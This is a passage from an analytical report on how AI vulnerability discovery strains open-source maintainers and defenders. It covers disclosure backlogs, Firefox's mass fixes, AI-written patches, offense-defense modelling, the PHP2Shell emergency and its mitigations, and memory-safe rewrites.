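Some fixes also go unrecorded because maintainers do not always announce them, and Anthropic then has to search the code with Claude to find them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found many duplicates among its reports and dropped them from the November totals. The May totals may still contain some, in which case the backlog grew by slightly more than the subtraction gives. The count covers released fixes, whether or not users have installed them.

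The total also mixes dangerous flaws with minor ones. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them, or 14%, compared with 22 of the other 1,066, or 2%. Maintainers were evidently dealing with the worst flaws first, so the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. Anthropic put the average time to patch a severe flaw at two weeks, but that average can include only flaws that have already been patched.

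Reporting an unfixed flaw privately also does not make it more useful to an attacker, since it was already in the software. The flaw becomes dangerous when an attacker finds it independently or the disclosure deadline passes. A backlog of this size will matter more once Anthropic's shorter deadlines take effect in January 2027.

### Why checking takes longer than fixing

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of installations. The early AI-written reports he received were made up but sounded confident. One described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. In February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. Stenberg told a technical meeting in October that the reports improved after that and kept coming in large numbers (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). Josh Aas describes the same change in ISRG's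 *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). An AI-written report in 2025 was probably worthless, but one in 2026 probably describes a real bug, though it may well misjudge its severity.

Better reports take longer to handle. A maintainer can quickly reject a report about a function that doesn't exist, but a polished and technically correct one takes hours or days, by Stenberg's account, because someone has to work out whether an attacker could really use the bug. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Maintainers also have to read duplicate reports, because several people run the same tools and report the same flaw.

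Suppose Quayside's volunteers have 15 hours a week in total, and each report takes five hours to check and one hour to fix. They can handle 2.5 reports a week. If an AI model writes every patch perfectly and instantly, they can handle three. If each report instead comes with a reliable demonstration of the flaw that cuts checking to one hour, they can handle 7.5 while still writing every patch themselves.

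Stenberg quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, a firm that sells security software. An AI scan of a company's 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them all, before fixing any. That time would cost about $128,000, more than 400 times the price of the scan.

A Linux Foundation survey found that large projects receive the most low-quality AI material and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project says in ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* that grants alone will not solve the problem and that maintainers need help sorting and processing the reports.

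Senders can help by doing more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Senders can also supply fixes with their reports, as the security firm Trail of Bits does in one initiative. The initiative has reported 2,036 potential bugs. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of them and have another 213 fixes waiting.

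That is a fix for 23% of reports, compared with 12% on Anthropic's dashboard. The comparison is rough because the two programmes cover different projects over different periods, but it fits the idea that maintainers have less left to do when a report includes a patch.

### How Firefox fixed 423 flaws in a month

In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, or about 14 a day. It had fixed 420 in the previous 15 months, according to a chart reproduced by Willison. By comparison, the hundreds of open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard together fixed about three of Anthropic's findings a day.

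Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423 flaws. Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity, meaning ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Outsiders reported another 41, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 with various models and older methods.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that more than 100 people contributed code to the work, while others tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla already had tools for fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to see if it crashes. Its engineers built a system on top of these tools that lets a model write and run a test for each suspected flaw, so the system can discard any it cannot reproduce. They then connected it to their tools for removing duplicates, assigning bugs and shipping updates.

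Mozilla had handled a smaller batch in February, when Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic's researchers sent each report with a minimal test that reproduced the problem. Engineers began adding fixes to the code within hours, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*.

Earlier design work reduced the number of flaws to fix. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that separates a website's code from the rest of the computer, by tampering with basic objects that other code relied on, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. In 2026 its engineers watched the models try this kind of escape many times and fail.

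何 (2026) reports in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* that security repairs now take 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier. Mozilla also got free access to powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Free access would help Quayside's volunteers too, but they have no staff to move from other work.

Other well-funded developers have also sped up their repairs. Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June. The security company Palo Alto Networks put out one release with more than five times its usual number of patches. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Repairs now take up a lot of resources at these companies, but the companies still use what the models find.

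### How well AI writes patches

The best-known test of automated repair is a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US military. In the 2025 final, AI systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted, and tried to patch them without human help. According to figures published at the time, the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, give 86% and 68%. By either count, the systems patched about four fifths of what they found. In the semi-final a year earlier, they found 37% and patched 25%, about two thirds of what they found.

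The systems in the final also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, at an average cost of $152 per task. Planted flaws are an easier test of repair than real ones, because the organisers know what is wrong and can check each patch against the answer.

Newer models have produced patches on a much larger scale. Companies used an Anthropic tool to patch 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 more flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla. These totals are less informative than DARPA's percentages because they leave out the patches that engineers rejected or rewrote.

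A system that writes patches needs a way to check them. In its account of the February work on Firefox, Anthropic describes two automatic tests. One checks whether the original bug can still be triggered, and the other runs the program's existing tests to see whether the patch has broken something else. Anthropic warns that a patch can pass both and still not be good enough, and advises maintainers to review these patches as carefully as they would any outsider's.

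Suppose a model patches Quayside by rejecting any file name longer than 50 characters. Overlong names can no longer overwrite memory, and the existing tests pass because none of them uses a name that long. But a hospital's scanner gives its files 60-character names, so the hospital can no longer upload its scans. Another patch might check the length when someone uploads a file but not when they rename it, so a renamed file could still overwrite memory. A volunteer who knows Quayside well would probably notice both problems, but only after taking time to think about how people use the program.

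Careless repair at this scale could also do damage. 何 reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that the flood of AI-found flaws could lead to more outages if companies handle it badly.

### Whether removing flaws leaves attackers with fewer

Fixing one flaw in a program that has six removes a sixth of what an attacker could use, but fixing one in a program that has 6,000 makes no noticeable difference. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether software flaws are sparse, as in the first program, or dense, as in the second. The same year Dan Geer, another security specialist, proposed that the US government outbid everyone else for newly found flaws and make them public. Buying flaws this way would exhaust the supply only if they were sparse.

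In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Eric Rescorla (2005) studied how often people found flaws in several widely used products as they aged, and saw no clear sign that the flaws were running out. He questioned whether it was worth searching for flaws at all. If attackers were unlikely to find a flaw themselves, publishing it would mostly endanger people who were slow to patch.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*. They followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, for seven and a half years. The rate of discovery of flaws that had been in the code from the start fell over time, but people still took more than two and a half years to report half of them. The study shows that careful developers can reduce the number of old flaws, though only as fast as people can find them.

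The size of the stock matters a great deal. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, an attacker secretly holds three of them, and defenders find and fix 90 at random. The probability that they have fixed all three of the attacker's is

(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73

so the attacker keeps at least one with probability 27%. If the program has 10,000 flaws and the defenders fix 90, the attacker almost certainly keeps at least one, and has a 97% chance of keeping all three.

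In this example, finding flaws without fixing them does almost nothing to stop the attacker. If the defenders find 90 of the 100 flaws but fix only 11 of those 90, about the share fixed on Anthropic's dashboard, the attacker still has at least one unfixed flaw to use with probability 99.9%.

The example assumes that each side finds flaws at random. Chauvin suggests in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers and defenders who search the same code with the same model will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defence. Suppose the program has 10,000 flaws but current models can find only 100 of them. If defenders fix 90 of those 100, and the attacker's three flaws also came from a current model, the attacker's chance of keeping at least one is back to 27%. Defenders can therefore make progress even when a program has many flaws, as long as attackers cannot find most of them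 either. They would have to start again whenever a better model could find many more.

### What happens as both sides search harder

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that in some kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, greater investment by both attackers and defenders helps the attackers at first and the defenders later.

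A simplified model shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, each side independently finds a share *p* of them, and the defenders fix a share *f* of what they find. The number of flaws that the attackers have found and can still use is

*A* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *fp*)

For a program with 100 flaws, the results are:

| Share each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Fix 80% | Fix 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
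| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 80 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 88 |

When attackers and defenders both search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attackers can use nearly everything they find. The overlap grows as both sides find more, and once they find almost everything, the defenders have found nearly all the flaws the attackers have. If the defenders fix everything they find, the attackers have the most usable flaws when each side finds half of all the flaws.

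If the defenders fix only 12%, they never gain the later advantage. In this model, the attackers' total peaks at *p* = 1/(2*f*), which is below 100% only if the defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. If they fix less than half, better search tools for both sides always leave the attackers with more usable flaws. This is a strong reason to treat repair as the bottleneck.

The 12% figure is a snapshot and should rise as more fixes arrive. The model also treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but maintainers fix the severe ones first. It describes one program at a time, so Firefox could already be near the left-hand column while a volunteer project remains near the right-hand one.

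There may also be no single balance between attack and defence to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) reviews nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged. People also use "balance" to mean different things, including the cost of an attack, the damage it does and a country's power to threaten others. A cheap tool for finding software flaws might leave browsers with fewer of them while making small companies easier to extort.

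### Mozilla's case that defenders can win

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers' long-held advantage is ending. Until recently, a skilled person could find flaws that no automated tool could. An attacker could spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders had to protect the whole program. Mozilla says Mythos Preview can find every kind of flaw that a human expert can. It has found no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, which Mozilla takes as a sign that better models will not uncover wholly new kinds. Developers build a browser in separate parts so that people can understand it, and Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite".

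The number of flaws can be finite and still very large, so the argument depends on how many are left. Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it examined. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code. Stenberg also says that new findings tend to be less serious, and he expects the rate of discovery to slow eventually.

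Geer suggested estimating the stock with a method that biologists use to count animals. If two equally thorough searches remove *n*₁ and then *n*₂ flaws, the original number was about

*n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂)

If a second search finds almost as many new flaws as the first, this implies that the total number of flaws is large. Aggarwal and Singh give a hypothetical example in which one AI search finds 800 flaws and a second finds 720 more, which would imply a total of 8,000. They conclude that flaws have always been dense, but they cannot establish that from a hypothetical example.

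In Firefox, Mythos Preview found 271 flaws and GPT-6 Cyber later found 81. From these counts, the formula gives a total of about 387, with only 35 left after both searches. This estimate is probably far too low. In August, Mozilla (2026) individually listed 54 flaws that it had fixed in a single release, Firefox 154, and credited only five of them to OpenAI. Outsiders had reported most of the others, though some of the 54 may have been in new code. The formula also assumes that both searches were equally thorough, which is unlikely with two different models.

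Fix counts are also hard to compare over time. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that many recent releases contained more security fixes. But Mozilla has also begun publishing a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds internally, instead of grouping them, so the number of CVE entries would rise even if the number of flaws did not. The 27% of engineering effort that Firefox was spending on repairs in November is better evidence that there were still flaws left to fix.

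New code can also add flaws. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code may become too complex for people to understand, and that its flaws may then multiply faster than anyone can find them. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) says a Linux Foundation study has already found that AI coding tools add to "security debt", the security problems that a project leaves for later. Mozilla plans to have models check each change as engineers add it. This could keep new flaws out of Firefox, but it would not help projects that add AI-written code without such checks.

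Chauvin expects defenders to gain in the long run but predicts a rough transition in 2026 and 2027, because many users are slow to install fixes. In 2025 about 4,000 flaws were rated critical, while CISA added only about 240 to its catalogue of exploited flaws. Chauvin attributes most of that difference to attackers' lack of time, a limit that AI can ease. Records of real attacks cannot yet show whether Chauvin is right, because evidence of exploitation often appears long after a flaw becomes public, as The Next Web notes, and Glasswing began only in April.

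Mozilla's argument is strongest for a program like Firefox, which has paid engineers and updates itself. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but cannot reliably patch them. To protect that software, he imagines AI systems that inspect incoming data and block an attack before it reaches the flaw.

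## Defending systems before a fix exists

The AI inspector that Schneier imagines would be a new way to block attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed. Organisations can already block many such attacks, and some of their measures work even when the defenders don't know the flaw exists. Such mitigations can only buy time or limit the damage. In October 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP tested them on a very large scale.

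### Measures that work without a patch

Suppose the hospital's Quayside server still has the file-name flaw and there is no patch. The hospital can still interfere at every step of an attack. The attacker has to reach the server, send it an overlong name, run commands, move on to something valuable, and steal or encrypt it before anyone reacts.

The hospital can take the server off the open internet and make staff log in to a gateway first. Strangers then cannot send the server anything, so this works even against flaws that nobody has discovered. It does not stop an intruder who is already on the hospital's network, and the gateway may have flaws too. Citrix Bleed, for example, was a flaw in this kind of equipment. A public website cannot stay behind a gateway for long, because the public needs to reach it.

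If the server has to stay public, a filter can inspect the traffic. A web application firewall compares each request with a set of rules, and one rule could reject any upload whose file name is too long. A filtering company can add the rule for all its customers at once, without touching their software. But somebody has to know about the flaw to write the rule, and attackers can vary their requests until one gets through. If the filter blocks each variation with probability *b*, and the attacker tries *n* of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is

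1 − *b*ⁿ

An attacker who tries 50 variations of an attack has a 92% chance of getting at least one past a filter that blocks 95% of such variations, and a 39% chance if the filter blocks 99%. These figures overstate the danger because they assume each variation succeeds or fails independently, when similar variations tend to fail together. But AI models make it easy to produce many variations, so it is safer to treat a filter as a way to gain a few days for patching.

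Least privilege means giving each program and person only the access their work requires. If Quayside runs under an account that can write only to the upload folder, an attacker who takes over Quayside can write only to that folder. Isolation adds a barrier around the program, such as a sandbox. A second flaw, like those GPT-6 Cyber exploited in Linux, can defeat either measure. Neither measure protects data the program needs to do its job.

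Network segmentation applies the same principle between machines. Internal barriers block any connection the hospital does not need, so an attacker who takes over a web server cannot use it to reach the patient records. Segmentation fails when the attacker uses a permitted connection or steals the password of an administrator who can cross the barriers.

Phishing-resistant login protects against stolen passwords. With a passkey or a hardware security key, the employee's device holds a secret that it never sends to the website. At login, the website sends a random number, and the device uses the secret to sign that number together with the website's address. A fake page has a different address, so the signature it collects is useless on the real site. Text-message codes lack this protection, because an employee can type one into a fake page and the attacker can use it seconds later. In a 2019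 study of its own accounts, Google found that text-message codes stopped 76% of targeted attacks, while security keys stopped all of them. But a security key doesn't stop the Quayside exploit, which needs no login, or a thief who copies an employee's login cookie.

Monitoring lets staff notice an intruder and cut them off before they finish, but it does not block anything by itself. The PaperCut intruders took over one network within minutes, so staff who don't see an alert until morning may be too late.

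Attackers often look for backups and delete them first, so a hospital needs at least one copy that attackers cannot access even with its administrators' passwords. It also needs to practise restoring from that copy, because an untested backup may be incomplete. Restoring from a backup does not undo the theft of patient records, and the restored server still has the flaw that the attackers exploited.

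### How PHP2Shell became an emergency

PHP runs on a website's server and assembles each page before sending it. PHP programmers rarely handle the computer's memory themselves, but the engine that runs their code does, and it is written in C, a language that makes memory mistakes easy.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives the maintainers' account of a delayed fix. In 2024, a developer fixing a different problem noticed that PHP could mishandle its internal data if it ran out of memory at the wrong moment. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit this flaw. The security team drew up several possible fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating new ways to crash them, or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team worked by consensus and struggled to choose, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay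 the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

AI-assisted audits ended the hesitation. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026, under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported that a stranger could use the old problem to run commands on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another security firm, Wiz, reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. The Foundation made fixing it the top priority, and its staff eventually worked around the clock and through weekends.

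The patches came out 71 days after Calif's report and also fixed a related flaw in how PHP recovers from fatal errors. The near-simultaneous reports support Anthropic's argument that AI makes independent discovery more likely. But a strict 30-day disclosure deadline would have expired on 10 September, almost six weeks before the maintainers had a fix.

The maintainers had planned the release for 22 October. They brought it forward by a day after the CVE numbers of the two flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell, began circulating online on the afternoon of 20 October. One of the maintainers, Daniel Scherzer, published the code at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

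Someone tried to exploit the PHP2Shell flaws on 17 October, four days before patches were released, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). One of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy systems that record attacks, logged the attempt. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned about the flaws, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by late that evening.

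Security agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider going offline. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down several systems until it could patch them safely (阿利恩 Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline, and a minister told the House of Lords that the aim was to protect data (McElroy (2026), in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*).

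Some of the outages may have had other causes. Several BBC programme pages and Edinburgh council's website also went down, but neither organisation had confirmed a connection with PHP when the BBC reported the outages. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre confirmed that it had taken its site offline because of the flaws.

### How many attacks succeeded

Reports about the scale of the attacks seem to contradict each other, mainly because they describe different dates and count different things:

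| Date of report | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October | Attempts seen by Cloudflare | Millions |
| 22 October | Confirmed break-ins at over 5 million WordPress sites using the Wordfence firewall | None |
| 26 October | Requests to decoys run by a laboratory in Delft | More than 50,000 |
| 26 October | Successful break-ins to one researcher's decoy servers | 35 |
| 28 October | Compromised firewalls | 24 |

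The millions of attempts are a poor guide to the damage, because an attempt takes an attacker almost no effort and many were only checks for vulnerable servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that more than 600 addresses contacted the Delft decoys, and that 171 of them had gone beyond probing to send malicious code.

The 35 successes prove that some exploits worked, but Adel Karimi, the researcher who recorded them, had deliberately set up his servers to favour the attacker. Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr said the important question was whether attackers could break in reliably and indiscriminately, and that the answer on 26 October was "a firm 'No'". Three days earlier, *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) had similarly reported "limited success".

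On 23 October, Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromising 24 firewalls and breaching a network linked to the US government. Unit 42's retraction does not cast doubt on the US case because it concerned a different victim.

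The American case is also consistent with the Wordfence figure, because Wordfence protects WordPress sites and would not detect an attack on a firewall, a device that controls traffic into a network. Some firewalls contain PHP, perhaps for the page where administrators change the settings. OffSeq, which collects reports of vulnerabilities, lists Palo Alto Networks devices among the confirmed victims.

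The most likely explanation is that a huge number of crude attacks mostly failed against ordinary websites, while a skilled group broke into selected equipment. The confirmed cases are a minimum, because some victims will not have noticed or reported a break-in. Attackers also had time to improve. Trail of Bits already had a private exploit that its chief executive described as reliable on standard servers. By 4 November, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) led with the claim that a new exploit "ravages servers". That suggests the attacks had become more effective, though the wording is strong given that break-ins to only two dozen firewalls are confirmed.

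### Which measures helped

Filtering reached the most people with the least effort. Cloudflare's rules took effect at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026). This was about 12 hours after the leak and before the patches. Cloudflare (2026) switched the rules on by default, so even customers who had never heard of PHP2Shell got them. The rules checked the server's replies as well as incoming requests, because the flaws could also expose passwords and other secrets held in memory.

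However, the filter came more than three days after the first known attempt and covered only websites whose traffic passes through Cloudflare. No one knows how many break-ins it prevented, because many of the exploits would have failed anyway. On 27 October, Cloudflare (2026) invited researchers to try to get past its PHP rules, a sensible precaution given how many unpatched sites were relying on the filter.

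Taking systems offline protected them more reliably but interrupted the service. EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026) reports that Wikimedia finished its emergency maintenance by 00:30 UTC on 22 October, so a prepared organisation did not have to stay offline for long. Others struggled to find out what they needed to disconnect. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell if it had installed.

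Don Smith of the security firm Sophos thought finding every copy of PHP was the biggest challenge, because it can be hidden inside other companies' products (阿利恩 Alion (2026), in *PHP2Shell漏洞風暴 BBC多個節目網頁暫時下線*). An owner who does not know that a firewall contains PHP will not patch it or restrict access to it. An up-to-date list of an organisation's software would have made every other measure quicker.

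Switching off a single feature can be enough to protect a system until a patch is ready. On 23 October, PHP's maintainers disclosed another flaw, which affected only unusual configurations, before they had a patch. They recommended turning off a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads (The Hacker News, *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk*, 2026). The fix was due on 19 November (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). For those 27 days, affected websites could stay online without upload progress tracking.

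PHP's November release fixed seven critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete October patch for PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Organisations that had installed the October patch on the day it came out still needed their other defences four weeks later.

Least privilege would have contained some attackers, because code they run through PHP starts with only the PHP process's permissions. It would not have contained Trail of Bits, whose exploit gained full control of the machine. Phishing-resistant login makes a password leaked from the server's memory much less useful, though it could not have kept anyone out of the server. It doesn't help with leaked API keys, which owners have to replace.

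Amazon advised victims to investigate back to at least 17 October, which they can do only if they have kept logs from that far back. Few victims have described what happened after a break-in, so there is little evidence about segmentation or backups.

Amazon also argued that organisations should now measure patching times in hours. That is good advice for the days after 21 October, but no patch was available between 17 and 21 October.

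### What restricting models could have changed

The flaws had been in PHP for more than ten years, and its maintainers had suspected one of them for two years before AI-assisted work proved it was dangerous. If nobody had been able to use such AI models, attackers might also have missed that flaw, but PHP's users would have been relying on luck.

Giving access only to selected defenders is a different policy, and it probably helped. Earlier in 2026, the PHP Foundation arranged a scan with Claude Mythos, and it later used an OpenAI tool to check reports and exploits. OpenAI's *patch the planet*, the programme behind Calif's audit, had also given defenders a restricted model. In the programme's first weeks, engineers at Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing system in less than a day, which normally takes skilled people much longer.

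Calif reported the PHP flaw three or four weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. If an equally capable open-weight model had appeared in June, attackers could have searched PHP before the audit began. But the repair took 71 days, most of them after the model's release. A faster decision in 2024 would have protected users better than any plausible delay to GLM-5.3.

Restrictions could have done less about the leak. If the attacker of 17 October got the details from somebody involved in the disclosure, limits on who can search for flaws would not have kept those details secret. Safeguards might still have slowed the attacker's work on an exploit. After 21 October, anyone could study the published fixes. Keeping strong models from less skilled attackers might have reduced the large number of attempts, but most of those seem to have failed anyway.

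### Whether the alarm was excessive

Writing for TechTarget on 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The answer depends on which response is being judged. Urging everyone to patch immediately was clearly right, because an attacker could take over a server without a password and patching cost most owners far less than a break-in would.

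Shutting down websites is harder to judge. Suppose that a day offline costs a council $20,000 in lost services and extra phone calls, and that a break-in would cost it $2 million. Closing the site for a day is worthwhile if it would prevent a break-in with more than a 1% chance of happening that day. On 21 October the council knew that attackers were trying the flaws on a massive scale, but not that most attempts would fail. A cautious council could reasonably have put the risk above 1%, especially if the server held residents' personal data. If the site held only opening hours, a break-in might cost $50,000, and the same closure would make sense only if the risk were above 40%.

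Some coverage exaggerated the flaws' reach. Wiz estimated that they affected about 70% of the web, a figure the BBC could not verify, and *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) put "70% of the internet" in its headline. Even if 70% of websites use PHP, an attacker could not easily break into all of them, because success depended on how each server was set up.

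There were probably few break-ins partly because so many people acted, but that doesn't explain all of it. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) noted that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, and OffSeq's later summary still reported millions of vulnerable servers. If the early exploits had been reliable, attackers should have broken into large numbers of those neglected servers within days, but Sophos and watchTowr had seen nothing like that by 26 October. The early exploits were evidently unreliable. That was fortunate for owners who had done nothing, but nobody could have counted on it when the warnings went out.

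### Removing a whole class of flaw

On 20 November, Cloudflare (2026) announced another emergency filter, for a flaw that let strangers corrupt memory in common web applications written in Ruby. Each of these filters deals with one flaw, whereas a memory-safe programming language prevents most memory-corruption flaws from arising.

In C and C++, the programmer decides how much memory to set aside and when to release it, and the language does little to catch mistakes. A program can write past the end of its space, as Quayside does with an overlong file name, or keep using memory after releasing it, as PHP did in one of the October flaws. Some memory-safe languages, such as Java, keep track of memory while the program runs. Rust does many of its checks earlier, when its compiler turns source code into a working program. The compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and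 Rust also checks lengths while the program runs. If Quayside's volunteers had written the upload feature in ordinary Rust, an overlong name would have caused an error instead of overwriting neighbouring memory. An attacker might still have been able to crash the server, but not to run commands on it.

The best evidence comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Jeff Vander Stoep of Google reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that memory flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%. The number of memory flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not shrink only because other flaws multiplied.

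Google also estimated that its Rust code has 0.2 memory flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw, caught before release, in about five million lines, and people have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the true rate were 50 times higher, it would still be a hundredth of the rate for C and C++. Engineers also had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often, so using Rust does not seem to have made the software less reliable.

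Google achieved most of this by writing new code in Rust and leaving old code alone. Rewriting a large working program used to be too expensive for most organisations.

### What AI-assisted rewriting costs

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer. Anthropic owns both Bun and Claude, so it has a stake in this account, but Bun's code is public and outsiders can inspect the result.

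GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. According to Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), the new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust and took about three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work, with a team's support, put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

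The AI bill leaves out salaries, testing and repairs after release. Both companies also had experts who knew the old program well. A factory whose control software came from a defunct supplier would pay more, because someone would first have to work out what the software is supposed to do.

### What a rewrite leaves behind

A memory-safe language does not ensure that a program does what its owner intended. Suppose Quayside lets any logged-in user download any other user's files because its code doesn't check who owns them. A faithful translation into Rust will have the same vulnerability. It also won't fix weak passwords or prevent an administrator from leaving a folder open to the internet.

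Some memory flaws can survive too, because Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", which relaxes some of the compiler's rules. Low-level software often needs such sections. The one memory flaw that Google found in Android's Rust code was in an unsafe section. The PHP2Shell flaws were partly in the engine's memory management, where a Rust version would probably need unsafe code. A model that translates old code line by line may use far more unsafe code than necessary, so the number of unsafe sections is a better measure of progress than the number of lines in Rust.

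Rewriting can also add flaws. Old code has often had years of testing and repair, and some of its odd-looking lines handle cases that nobody wrote down. At Bun's pace, a person would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day, to read everything. The engineer therefore has to rely heavily on automated tests, which can miss new flaws in rewritten code just as they can in AI-written patches.

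Suppose a program of 500,000 lines has 100 undiscovered flaws, 70 of them in its use of memory. A rewrite removes those 70 and keeps the other 30. If it also introduces one new flaw in every 10,000 lines, the new program has 80 flaws. At one in every 7,000 lines, it has about as many as the original. The rewrite may still be worthwhile, because memory flaws often let an attacker take over the whole machine, while many logic errors do less damage. But it is much more likely to be worthwhile for code that handles data from untrusted sources and has a long record of memory flaws than for a stable program that few people can reach.

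PHP's engine fits that description well, but AI would not remove the hardest part of replacing it. Many third-party add-ons depend on how the engine works internally, which is one reason the maintainers could not agree on a much smaller repair in 2024. A model could perhaps rewrite the add-ons too, but their authors would still have to check and accept the changes, and millions of website owners would have to install them.

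## Organisations that cannot keep up, and who should pay

A safer PHP would protect only the websites whose owners installed it, and many owners employ nobody to do so. A large technology company has a security team, software that tracks its machines, and managers who expect attacks, while a school may have one technician who also looks after its classroom equipment. The last premise in the case for downstream defence is that many organisations will not act without help. This premise holds up well, but sometimes doing the work for these organisations is better than giving them money or advice.

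### Why good defences spread slowly

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) use "trailing-edge" for organisations like the school, which rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The first figure may overstate the problem, because a business without a policy may own laptops that update automatically.

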